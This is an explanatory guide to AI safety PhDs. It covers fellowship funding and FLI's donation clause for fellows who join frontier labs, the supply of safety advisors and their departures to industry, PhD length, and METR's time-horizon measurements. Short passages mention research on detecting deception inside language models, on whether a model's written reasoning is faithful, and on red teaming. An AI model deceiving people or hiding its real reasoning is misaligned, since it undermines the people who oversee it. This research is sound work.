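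Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute chose five of the same fellows in 2022 and split the cost. If one funder had turned them down, the other would quite possibly have paid in full. Each funder could count five more safety students, but one funder's share may not have added any. Splitting the cost at least avoided paying twice and left both funders with money for other people.

It is harder to tell what fellows would have worked on without the award, and the answer can differ greatly between them. Lauro Langosco, a 2022 fellow, was already studying alignment with David Krueger, a Cambridge professor who supervised two of that year's fellows. Langosco would probably have continued anyway. The fellowship mostly saved Krueger money, which he could then spend on someone else. If that person was another safety student, the fellowship indirectly added one student to the field.

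Fellowships make a clearer difference to a student whose advisor works on something unrelated and has no money for safety research, because that student couldn't do the thesis without one. The Future of Life Institute tries to find such people by accepting existing PhD students only if they lack funding for safety work. But applicants report their own circumstances, and an advisor who could find the money has an incentive not to mention it. There is no equivalent test for people who haven't started a PhD.

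A reviewer of Buterin applications was more optimistic in *An appraisal of the Future of Life Institute*, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reviewer found most of the applications outstanding, and most came from a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that the Institute could expand the scheme without lowering its quality, and recommended it to donors. But these facts also support the objection, because outstanding applicants from a handful of universities are the most likely to find money elsewhere. A donor who wants to change what someone does might do better to fund a good applicant from a less famous department.

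The same reviewer saw other benefits that do not depend on the money. The fellowships make the academic route into safety more visible and signal to professors that the subject is respectable. The Institute's wider community of academics also introduced the reviewer to a future collaborator. Open Philanthropy had hoped for similar benefits from its gatherings. These effects are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured them.

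No funder appears to have published an evaluation of any of these schemes. The Future of Life Institute says its fellows have made "a deep and lasting impact" but gives no supporting figures, and 11 of the 15 papers it lists as results come from Zhijing Jin's lab. It would not be very difficult for Open Philanthropy to test its own fellowship properly. It turned down more than 1,100 applications over the first four classes and presumably has notes on those that nearly succeeded. Comparing the theses of the last few people it accepted with those of the first few it rejected would give a rough idea of whether the money changed anyone's subject. The sample would be small, but the comparison would be better evidence than testimonials.

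The fellowships probably changed few people's decision to do a PhD and more people's choice of topic, though how many is unknown. The case for them is stronger now than in 2018. Federal grants are in trouble, so even good applicants are less likely to get a funded place, and a student who arrives with money may get a place that would otherwise not exist. The Buterin scheme has paused at a time when its money would probably make the most difference.

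### The condition on working for AI companies

The Buterin fellowship has a condition that the other schemes lack. Anyone who accepts it must confirm that they know the Institute considers moving from the fellowship to certain AI companies "a net negative for humanity", even to work on a safety team. They also agree to donate half of their gross pay, bonuses and stock options if they take a job at such a company within two years of completing the fellowship. The money goes each month to a charity that both the fellow and the Institute accept.

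The condition applies to companies that are racing to build AI at least as capable as humans and are not pushing for strong, binding regulation. The companies named are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

Suppose a fellow finishes in June 2029 and joins a safety team at one of those companies a year later, for a salary of $300,000 and $200,000 a year in stock. The fellow has to give away half of each, or $250,000 a year. That equals what the fellowship paid in stipend and research money over five years, excluding tuition. After three years in the job, the fellow has given away three times that amount. If the fellow instead spends two years at a university or nonprofit and joins the company in July 2031, they owe nothing.

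"Gross" means before tax, so the amount a fellow keeps depends heavily on how their country treats donations. Assuming a flat tax rate of 35% for simplicity, a fellow who can deduct the whole donation pays tax on only the remaining $12,500 and keeps $8,125 a month. A fellow who can deduct none of it pays $8,750 in tax on the full $25,000, donates $12,500, and keeps $3,750. American tax law generally lets people deduct large cash gifts to charity, so a fellow in California would keep closer to $8,125.

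The wording leaves some questions open that a prospective fellow should settle in writing. The job has to start within two years, but the donations have no stated end, so they might stop when the two years are up or continue for as long as the job does. In the example, the fellow would give away $250,000 in the first case and half of a career's pay in the second. It is also unclear what happens to someone who leaves the PhD early for a lab, since that person arguably never completes the fellowship. Stock options in a private company can also be difficult to transfer.

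The Institute's reason is that it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who expects to work for a frontier lab in three years has a motive to choose questions that the lab finds useful and to go easy on its safety record. Losing half the pay weakens that motive years before the student applies for a job. The Institute also plainly thinks that safety researchers help these companies more than they restrain them, and doesn't want to train staff for them. Some PhD fellows do go on to work at frontier labs. Collin Burns, an Open Phil fellow from 2021, is among the contributors to OpenAI's announcement of its Superalignment grants.

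People inside the companies argue about a similar question. In the LessWrong comments on Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, readers debated whether safety staff should give up their equity. One argument in favour was that outsiders would find their warnings easier to believe. A commenter on the other side thought colleagues would listen more to someone whose own shares also stood to lose value. Another had made a legally binding pledge to give half of their equity to charity. The Institute asks for something similar, but this person chose it freely and had an employer that matched the donation.

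The main objection to the condition is that it assumes safety researchers shouldn't join frontier labs, which is still an open question. Many people in the field think that safety teams at these labs do some of the most useful work, because they can study the newest models and influence how the company releases them. If they are right, the Institute is discouraging the people it trained from going where they could do the most good. Refusing to subsidise the move makes sense only to someone who shares the Institute's view of the companies.

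The clause is also a rather blunt way to remove a conflict of interest. In the example, the fellow still keeps $250,000 a year before tax, more than three times the $80,000 paid by the Future of Life Institute's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships*, which include the same clause. A person who mainly wanted money would still take the job. The clause might have more effect on someone with children or debts, whatever their motives. Enforcement is a problem too, because the Institute describes no way of checking anyone's pay. It also has to decide whether a company that starts campaigning for regulation still counts.

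On the other hand, nobody has to accept the fellowship, and the terms are public before anyone applies. The donations go to a charity the fellow has agreed to, not to the Institute. The condition may even improve the scheme by giving students who could get funding elsewhere a reason to do so, which leaves more money for those who couldn't. But some very good applicants will decline because they want to keep their options open, and these may include people who haven't made up their minds about the labs.

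The Institute has not said when it added the clause. It is absent from the 2021 announcement and from the terms that Jones published in August 2022, but it appears on the fellowship's page for the round that closed on 21 November 2025. The Institute therefore most likely added it between August 2022 and November 2025. The eight fellows of the first class accepted their awards under the older terms, so the condition presumably does not bind them. The US-China governance fellowship has no such clause on its page, although its fellows could also join an AI company, on a policy team. All the fellowships are paused, so nobody new is agreeing to the condition, and the Institute has not said whether it will keep it.

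## Why are advisors who work on AI safety scarce, and how much does that matter?

A student who wants an advisor who works on AI safety has perhaps one or two hundred people in the world to choose from. The number depends on what counts as safety work, and on how many professors in the public directories have since gone to work for AI companies.

### Counting the advisors

The longest public list of potential advisors is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Existential Safety Community* page, which had 64 faculty members in November 2026. Professors apply to join, and the Institute invites those "interested in free funding for grad students or postdocs", so even a professor with only a mild interest in safety has a reason to apply. Most members are computer scientists, but others include a law professor in San Francisco, an ethicist in Pavia and a lecturer at an observatory.

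*Potential PhD Supervisors, AI Alignment / Safety*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists 58 people by research area. They include 13 under truthful and honest AI, 11 under interpretability, four under security, and 17 who work across areas or on something else.

The two lists name 103 people, and only 19 are on both, which suggests that both lists miss many people. The 80,000 Hours list includes 19 of the 64 people on the Institute's list, or about 30%. If its 58 names are also about 30% of all safety advisors, there are around 195 in total. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

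That estimate is rough. Well-known professors are more likely to be on both lists, which would make the estimate too low. But the two organisations also have different ideas of what counts as safety work, which reduces the overlap and would make the estimate too high.

Some people with safety affiliations are on neither list. Emma Pierson, an assistant professor at Berkeley, is in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Our People* directory. Maksym Andriushchenko leads an AI safety and alignment group at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen, according to MATS's *Maksym Andriushchenko* page.

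Applicants can also use a database from Arkose, a nonprofit that encouraged machine learning researchers to move into safety. Unlike the other two lists, it records whether professors are looking for PhD students. Arkose defined safety fairly narrowly. Its list of jobs and funding, *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI* (2025), focuses on work "aimed at preventing loss of human control of very capable AI systems". Arkose has since closed for lack of funding and expected to update the database less often, so applicants should check any opening with the professor.

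Stanford's safety centre defines the subject much more broadly. Its *Our People* page lists students working on robot learning, formal verification (proving mathematically that a system behaves as specified) and the positioning of lunar rovers, alongside a master's student in alignment. Someone who wants to study deception in language models could easily apply to a centre with "AI safety" in its name and find few people to work with.

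### Where they are

Six universities have a quarter of the 103 people on the two lists.

| University | People on either list |
|---|---|
| Berkeley | Anca Dragan, Dan Klein, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Jacob Steinhardt |
| Oxford | Alessandro Abate, Fazl Barez, Yarin Gal, Michael (now Maike) Osborne, Philip Torr |
| Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer, Andrew Ilyas, Niloofar Mireshghallah, Aran Nayebi |
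| Princeton | Jaime Fernández Fisac, Ruth Fong, Tom Griffiths, Elad Hazan |
| Stanford | Clark Barrett, Chelsea Finn, Surya Ganguli, Tatsunori Hashimoto |
| Toronto | Roger Grosse, Zhijing Jin, Colin Raffel, Karina Vold |

The Boston area has nine advisors on the lists, at MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University and Tufts, more than any single university. This supports the commenter on Chughtai's guide who thought applicants underrated Boston. Outside these clusters, most universities on the lists have only one advisor, so a student there has no other safety advisor if that person leaves.

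Neither list is much use to applicants who want to study AI governance. Only a few people on either work in law, ethics or philosophy, and there seems to be no equivalent directory for politics departments.

### How many students could they take?

Nobody seems to publish how many people apply for or start AI safety PhDs, so any estimate of the odds of getting a place has to rest on assumptions. One of these, the number of places each advisor offers, has a little evidence behind it. On their *Prospective students* page, an advisor at Cambridge offered one or two places for autumn 2026, plus one shared with a colleague in Tübingen.

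Everything else in the table is an assumption. The middle column is based on the assumptions that professors missing from the lists roughly make up for those who have left or aren't recruiting, and that half of the new students write a thesis on safety, since many of these professors also work on other subjects.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisors taking students (assumed) | 50 | 100 | 200 |
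| New students each per year (assumed) | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Share who work on safety (assumed) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Safety places per year | 25 | 75 | 300 |
| Places per 100 applicants, if 500 people apply | 5 | 15 | 60 |
| Places per 100 applicants, if 1,000 people apply | 2.5 | 7.5 | 30 |

The 500 and 1,000 are also guesses. For comparison, 240 people applied for the 2026 Cooperative AI fellowship, which covers only part of the field but also accepts students who already have a place.

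The range is too wide to estimate any one person's odds, but it gives an idea of how many students one professor adds. In the middle case, each advisor adds 0.75 safety students a year, so a department that hires one gains about three over four years. An advisor who takes 1.5 students a year for a five-year degree has seven or eight at any time, and all of them have their work disrupted if that advisor takes a job at a lab.

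These figures also leave out students who write a safety thesis under an advisor in another field. Nobody knows how many there are, and they may well outnumber the rest.

### Few senior people, and slow hiring

Universities have few safety professors partly because the field was tiny when today's professors were students. According to an old recruitment appeal, reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *If you’re an “AI safety lurker,” now would be a good time*, no university in the world had a graduate programme in long-term AI safety at the time. Even in 2022, only about 300 people worked full-time on technical safety research, inside or outside universities, according to *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The same author estimates 600 for 2025.

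Academic careers add a delay of several years, because a new professor has usually finished a PhD and often done a few more years of research. Naomi Saphra, for example, became a research fellow at Harvard's Kempner Institute in 2023 and started as an assistant professor at Boston University in July 2026 (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Celebrates Research Fellows Naomi Saphra and Alex Damian*). Some people are faster. Andriushchenko received his PhD in 2024 and already has his own group, and Zhijing Jin went from Buterin fellow to Toronto professor in about four years.

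The supply is growing, however. The Future of Life Institute listed 34 faculty members in April 2024, and its list has nearly doubled in the two and a half years since. Some of the 30 new members, such as Philip Torr, are established professors, so adding them didn't require new hiring. Fourteen of the 30 are assistant professors, the most junior permanent-track rank in America. All 34 earlier members are still listed, which suggests that the Institute doesn't remove people who leave academia.

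### Professors leaving for the labs

At least three people on the lists have taken jobs at frontier labs. Both directories list Samuel Bowman at New York University and Anca Dragan at Berkeley. Bowman leads a safety team at Anthropic, according to the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Dragan joined Google DeepMind. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article on universities losing researchers by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reported that she went for the data, computing power and budget that frontier safety research requires. Applicants can't tell from either directory whether Bowman or Dragan still takes students.

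The third is Ben Levinstein, a philosopher at the University of Illinois on the 80,000 Hours list. He was on leave at Anthropic and decided to stay permanently from autumn 2026, according to Leiter Reports' *Levinstein from Illinois/Urbana to Anthropic (!)* (2026).

Departures seem to have sped up in 2026. 张, in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, cites reporting by The Information that Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois went to Meta in July, and that Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California went to DeepMind on sabbatical in March. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), relaying an article in The Atlantic, put the number of current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind at more than 80. Observers think the total is higher. However, the figure includes physicists, economists and mathematicians, so it overstates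 the loss of people who could supervise a safety thesis.

Pay is one reason advisors are scarce. *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a University of Chicago summary of a study of AI researchers, reports that those who left for industry earned 63% more than similar people who moved between universities. They also published 65% fewer papers a year. The gap in pay is widest at the top. 爱范儿 reported, from what appears to be the same study, that annual pay for the best-paid 1% rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities.

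Researchers under 40 were about six times as likely to leave a university as older ones, and nearly half of the Institute's new members are assistant professors, most of whom are presumably young. If young safety professors leave at the same rate as other young AI researchers, some of the field's growth since 2024 won't last.

A professor on leave may also not return in time to help a current student. About 70% of those who moved were still in companies five years later, which is as long as many PhDs take. Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist whom 张 quoted, expects most colleagues who joined labs on sabbatical to stay. He said it would be hard to give up the labs' resources and return to supervising graduate students who have very little equipment.

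Some professors work for both a university and an AI company. Before ChatGPT, labs including OpenAI and DeepMind often let established academics keep a part-time university post, so they could still train graduate students. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), professors disagreed about whether these arrangements had become rarer. Students benefit from an advisor who knows what the newest models can do, but an advisor with a split post has less time for supervision and may have results they aren't allowed to discuss.

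Students sometimes leave with their advisor. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026), the paper behind the Chicago summary, recounts that when Geoffrey Hinton sold his startup to Google in 2013, two of his graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, went with him. That worked out well for them, but students a year into a degree, or without a famous result, would more likely have to find another advisor in the same department, who may have no funding for safety research.

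These moves may be good for safety overall, since Dragan presumably does more useful safety research with DeepMind's models than she could with a university's. But she and Bowman also used to train people, and the labs don't award PhDs. TuttoTech mentioned the hope that some professors will come back with new skills, though the 70% figure makes that hard to count on.

Governance is losing people in a similar way. Google and Anthropic hired three leading economists from Stanford, Chicago and Virginia to study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warned that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

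### Does it matter if the advisor isn't interested in safety?

An advisor's interest in safety and the care they take in research don't always go together. In an online argument about whether safety researchers should do PhDs, one critic worried mainly about carelessness. The critic thought that many PhDs teach bad research methods, encourage writing that sounds clever instead of explaining things, make people possessive about ideas, and sometimes reward fraud. The critic accepted that many PhDs avoid these faults, but thought almost any other job would be better preparation for research than a PhD with an advisor who doesn't seem to do clear, honest, high-quality work, even if that were someone's only offer.

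Adam Gleave, the 2022 Open Phil fellow, agreed that students should look for an honest and careful advisor, and thought there were enough of them that nobody needed to compromise. He disagreed about the other jobs. He argued that any PhD will drill in certain habits:

- comparing a new method against a baseline, meaning a simple or existing method
- running an experiment several times with different random starting points
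- reporting confidence intervals, which show how much the result might vary by chance

He said that safety research by people without a PhD or close mentoring often lacks these. He also pointed out that students learn from courses, lab mates, senior postdocs and reviewers of their papers as well as from their advisor, and have to work out which of them to listen to.

Gleave had seen plenty of people do PhDs under flawed advisors, and most became fine researchers. He admitted that this is weak evidence, because admissions committees choose people who might have done well anywhere. Neither he nor the critic had data. Whether the critic's advice is good also depends on the alternative to the PhD. A year at a well-run nonprofit with an experienced mentor probably beats a PhD with a dishonest advisor, but a year alone on a small grant may not, because nobody would notice a missing baseline.

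Peer review is also a weaker safeguard than Gleave's reply suggests. Reviewers can ask for confidence intervals, but they can't see the ten runs a student left out because the advisor didn't like the results. If the whole group works that way, the student's lab mates will teach the same habit. The critic seems right about dishonest advisors, and Gleave seems right about mediocre or inattentive ones, who must be much more common.

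Students whose advisors are careful but uninterested in safety may not learn to judge which results matter for it. Gleave conceded that a PhD does very little to teach this unless other people in the program care about safety. An interpretability student might learn to run excellent experiments and publish papers without anyone asking whether the method would still work on a deceptive model.

Outside their lab, students can develop judgement about what matters for safety more easily than good research habits. A student can discuss three possible projects with an outside safety researcher in an afternoon, but learning to run experiments properly takes months of close supervision. If a student has to choose, a careful advisor in another field who will allow a safety topic is usually better than an enthusiastic safety advisor who is sloppy or never available.

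In politics, law and philosophy, an uninterested advisor does less harm because students have more say over their topic. The advisor still needs to know enough about the technology to notice when the student has misunderstood it. A second supervisor from computer science can help with that.

### Ways around the shortage

Adding a second supervisor is the most formal solution, because the university recognises the outside expert. Stanford and Oxford both allow versions of this, and the Cambridge advisor's shared student in Tübingen shows that it can work across countries. A second supervisor who only reads one draft a year is not much help, so it's worth agreeing in advance how often everyone will meet.

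Students can work with an outside mentor without any paperwork. SPAR, which matches mentees with researchers, had 137 projects in spring 2026, including one run by Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun at Berkeley on detecting signs of deception inside a model. Durham AI Safety's *AI Safety Project Support* guide recommends Effective Thesis, which offers students free advice from a working alignment researcher. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week and that occasional comments on a document aren't enough. Few outside mentors can offer that much throughout a PhD, so they are more useful when a student is choosing between projects or has a nearly finished draft.

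Students can also work temporarily from a city with many safety researchers, as Chughtai suggested. In 2025, Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, offered visits of three to six months, according to *Learn more context on large-scale risks from advanced AI*. The visits were unpaid, so a student would need a stipend that continued while they were away and an advisor willing to meet by video.

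Internships at a nonprofit or a lab's safety team pay, and the student works with people who regularly debate what matters. A summer internship in the second or third year helps more than one near the end of the PhD, because the student can still change the thesis.

Funding sometimes brings an advisor into the field. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds the University of Cambridge's *PhD Studentship in Monitoring and Increasing LLM Safety*, a single place in the engineering department. The project begins by studying whether the reasoning a language model writes out is faithful to how it reached its answer. A student with a sympathetic advisor could suggest applying for a similar grant. This route is slow, but it produces a professor who has supervised a safety thesis and may take another student.

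Arkose tried to recruit senior people directly. It held one-to-one calls with 311 machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025, and 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had sped up their involvement in safety. Only about half gave feedback, and they gave it right after the call, so the figure is weak evidence of what they did next. Every major funder of this kind of work turned Arkose down or didn't reply, and most never explained why.

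### What to ask an advisor's students

Applicants with an offer should read two or three of the group's recent papers and look for baselines, repeated runs and confidence intervals. Then they should talk to the students, as Gleave advises, and ask questions that are hard to answer with a vague compliment. "Is your advisor supportive?" nearly always gets a yes. It's more useful to ask:

- How often did you meet last month, and for how long?
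- Who chose your current project, and when did the advisor last let someone drop one?
- What happened the last time a result didn't replicate?
- Has anyone left without finishing, and would they talk to me?
- Has anyone here worked on something the grant didn't cover, and who paid?

Former students can speak more freely, since current ones still need the advisor's letter of recommendation. A student who left is often the most informative but may have a grievance, so it's best to also ask someone who stayed about the same events.

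Applicants should also ask an advisor whether they hold or are considering a post at a company, how many days a week the post takes or would take, and who would supervise the student if the advisor left. Few professors can promise to stay for five years, but those who have considered the last question can usually name a colleague. If the student plans to work on safety, that colleague should be willing to let them continue.

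## How long does a PhD take, and how much does AI change in that time?

The typical American PhD in computer science takes a little under six years, and AI models can change a great deal in half that time. In March 2023, the best models could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person three or four minutes. By March 2026, they could complete about half of those that take about two working days. The comparison is imperfect because the second figure is uncertain and a PhD isn't a single six-year project that has to stay relevant until the end.

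### The American figures

The best data come from the Survey of Earned Doctorates, an annual US census of new research doctorates run by the statistical agency NCSES. The 2024 round covers the 58,131 people who earned one between July 2023 and June 2024. The computing rows below come from NCSES's *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex*, and the last two from its *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*.

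| 2024 graduates (median years) | Since bachelor's degree | Since starting graduate school | Since starting the doctoral programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Other computer and information sciences | 9.3 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| All science and engineering | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| All fields | 8.6 | 7.3 | 5.7 |

The graduate school clock includes time in a master's programme, as the Council of Graduate Schools (2010) explained. The doctoral programme clock usually leaves it out, unless the master's was in the same field at the same university or the doctorate required it. Someone who does a two-year master's, works for a year, and then spends five and a half years on a PhD at another university would take 8.5 years by the first clock and 5.5 by the second. About 70% of computer science graduates had a master's, so the two figures often differ.

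The 5.7-year figure is the more useful one for someone deciding whether to start a PhD, and it fits Stanford's estimate of five to six years. The 2023 edition of the NCSES table gives the same computer science figures, 5.7 and 6.8 years. The median time from starting graduate school to finishing a science or engineering PhD rose from 6.4 years in 1974 to 7.7 in 1994, then fell back to 6.8. The degree has not become shorter in fifty years, even though computers have improved. Current AI tools might shorten it, but people who graduated in 2024 did most of their research before those tools could do much of it.

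Few students finish much faster than the median. The Computing Research Association's *Time to Degree in Computing* (2014) found that fewer than 10% of graduates finished less than five years after entering graduate school. The association's more recent guide, *How long does a PhD take?*, notes that theorists usually finish sooner than people who build computer systems. The choice of problem, the advisor and the funding also affect the time.

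The survey covers only people who received a doctorate, so these figures don't show how many students quit, including those who leave early for a lab job. A department where half the students quit could have the same median as one where everyone finished. An applicant can ask a department how many people started in a given year, such as 2018, and what happened to each of them.

### Europe, and the wait before starting

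The British and European figures are mostly contract lengths and deadlines, such as Oxford's four-year limit, rather than the time students take. Most are much shorter than 5.7 years, but European students have often done a master's first. A two-year master's plus a standard four-year Dutch PhD comes to six years, compared with 6.8 for the equivalent American figure.

Applicants also wait about nine months between applying and starting. Someone who applies in December 2026 starts in about September 2027 and, at the American median, finishes in mid-2033, six and a half years after applying. An Oxford student who meets the deadline finishes by autumn 2031.

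### Measuring how fast AI changes

The usual yardstick is METR's time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long the successful ones take. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

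P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance that the model succeeds on a task that takes a person time t, and β controls how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. The horizon h is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. With h at 16 hours and β at 1, a model would succeed on 80% of four-hour tasks and about 29% of forty-hour ones.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. Models usually take much less time than people on the tasks they complete.

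GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has a horizon of about 3.5 minutes on the version of the measure that METR (2026) published in January. METR evaluated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is at least a 270-fold increase in three years, or one doubling every four and a half months.

METR is cautious about the second figure. When it added Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

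METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, has estimated a time horizon of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models, but he extrapolated from Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores.

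### How far to trust the yardstick

Two re-analyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual numbers. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's own January revision shows how much the estimates depend on the choice of tasks. It cut the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%.

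The other re-analysis, Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are all almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 started near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, which accounts for about three of the eight doublings since. The other five are still a lot of progress for three years.

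A more serious problem is that the tasks are tidier than real research, because they are self-contained and a computer can check the answers. OpenAI's November update on its own researchers' use of AI, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the task length at which agents succeed half the time at around two to four hours in October, far below the 16 hours METR measured in March.

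Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates an even wider gap by requiring 80% success. At that threshold, he puts the horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI's real tasks and 9 minutes for Google's, 33 and 41 times shorter than estimates based on METR's chart. He had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools.

Naam is probably right that the benchmark exaggerates what AI can do in a working lab. But OpenAI's success rate on those two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March in seven months, less than one academic year, so AI is also changing real research quickly for PhD students, even if it started from a lower level there.

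### What happens during the wait and the degree

The nine months between applying to a PhD and starting it are long enough for AI to change a lot. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that the length of tasks AI can complete has doubled every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would multiply by about 2.4 during the wait. It would multiply by nearly five if it doubled every four months, and by more than eight if it doubled every 89 days, the rate METR measured for the period since 2024.

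Extending the same calculation over a whole degree gives nonsensical results. Starting from 16 hours, doubling every seven months for 5.7 years gives tasks of about seven working years, and doubling every four months gives tasks of over a thousand working years. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) warned that speculating about horizons of months or years is "fraught", partly because people usually do work that long in teams. A student starting in 2027 can reasonably expect AI to be very different by graduation, but can't use the trend to predict what it will be able to do.

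The pace may also be increasing. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that its models' benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Naam cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration.

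### A student who started in 2021

Nobody seems to have tracked a group of AI safety theses to see how many went out of date. Comparing a hypothetical student's progress with real research from the same years can show how a thesis goes out of date. This student applied to American departments in December 2020, started in autumn 2021 and follows a timetable like Stanford's. At the median pace they will finish in mid-2027, so they are still enrolled.

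In the first year, 2021–22, the student takes courses and tries out advisors. According to Naam, the best models in early 2020 could reliably do tasks that take a person a few seconds. The student's first project catalogues the mistakes language models make when writing short programs.

**Second year, 2022–23.** OpenAI releases GPT-4 in March 2023, and much of the catalogue now describes models that few people use. The student loses some months of work as a result, but has not yet taken the qualifying exam or had a thesis topic approved.

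In the third year, 2023–24, the student moves to red teaming. Stephen Casper's 2023 paper is a real example of this work. The specific harmful outputs a red team finds in a 2023 model soon stop mattering much. A procedure for finding them stays useful longer because other people can run it on the next model, though they won't know whether it still works until they try it.

Casper's paper with two other fellows, on the limits of reinforcement learning from human feedback, covers a longer-lasting problem. People can't reliably rate answers they don't understand, and better models probably make this worse.

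In the fourth year, 2024–25, the student's thesis proposal is due in spring. The student wants to measure how long a task AI agents can complete, but METR publishes its time horizon paper in March 2025. The topic is still important, but a nonprofit with paid experts and more staff has published first. Students in a fast-moving field probably lose topics this way as often as they lose them to new models.

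**Fifth and sixth years, 2025–27.** METR's own work now starts to go out of date. It enlarges its set of tasks in January 2026, warns in May that the set can't measure the strongest models reliably, and adds much longer tasks in November. The first set of tasks lasted about 14 months, from the paper to the warning. But METR still defines difficulty by human working time, so Fithian's statistical question about how human time translates into difficulty for AI also applies to the new tasks, and a student who had chosen it in 2025 would still have a thesis topic.

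Results about what a particular model can or can't do seem to go out of date fastest, often within a year or two. Methods last longer, and questions about people, mathematics or statistics last longest. A thesis on a subject that dates quickly can still be good if its author treats the current model as an example of a more general problem.

Governance theses go out of date for different reasons. A new model matters less to a politics student than a new law or a change of government, either of which can suddenly make an analysis of a proposed rule outdated. But the question of how two rival countries could check each other's compliance with an AI agreement will probably still be open in 2033.

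### Why the comparison can mislead

Computer science students publish throughout the degree, and the delay between an experiment and its paper is usually months. Comparing the full 5.7 years with METR's chart therefore overstates how much AI changes before a result is published. The imagined student's red-teaming results, for example, came out while the models they described were still in use.

The student could also change subject twice without losing much time, because the thesis proposal came so late. Changing subject is harder on a three-year project with a set topic. The topic has less time to become outdated, but a student who can't change it may have to spend the last year finishing work that no longer matters. Applicants for such a project may want to ask the supervisor what happens if the release of a new model resolves the research question in the first year.

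The horizon also covers the work where AI has improved fastest. Coding and mathematics have answers that a computer can check, so developers can train models on them by trial and error. Deciding what to research is much harder to train for. In its November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

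Even on routine lab work, AI agents' success varies widely by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve its models to users. A student who mainly writes code that others could specify exactly has more to worry about than one who mainly decides which experiment would settle an argument. Whether that makes a PhD a bad choice depends on what else the student could do in those years and how soon very advanced AI arrives.

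## If advanced AI may come soon, is a PhD still worth starting?

A PhD student does less useful research now in the hope of doing better research later. If AI overtakes human researchers in 2031, someone who starts a PhD in 2027 may never get to do that better research. They would have plenty of time for it after five or six years of training if AI didn't overtake researchers until 2050. Much of the disagreement about PhDs therefore comes from differing AI timelines, meaning people's probabilities for when AI will match or exceed humans at most work.

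Short timelines are a weak reason for someone without a safety job offer to turn down a PhD, because they couldn't start useful work immediately anyway. The choice is much closer for someone who could, and it depends as much on how urgent the work is as on when they expect advanced AI to arrive.

### Personal fit and the median date

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, argued that a person's fit with a particular PhD should matter more than any forecast. He was a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours at the time but was giving his own view.

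His example was a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about when artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would arrive. The median forecast was July 2027. But the forecasters gave only a 7% chance that AGI would arrive in 2027, compared with 41% for dates after January 2029 and 11% for no AGI before 2050. A plan based on the median would therefore have relied on a date that was very unlikely to be right.

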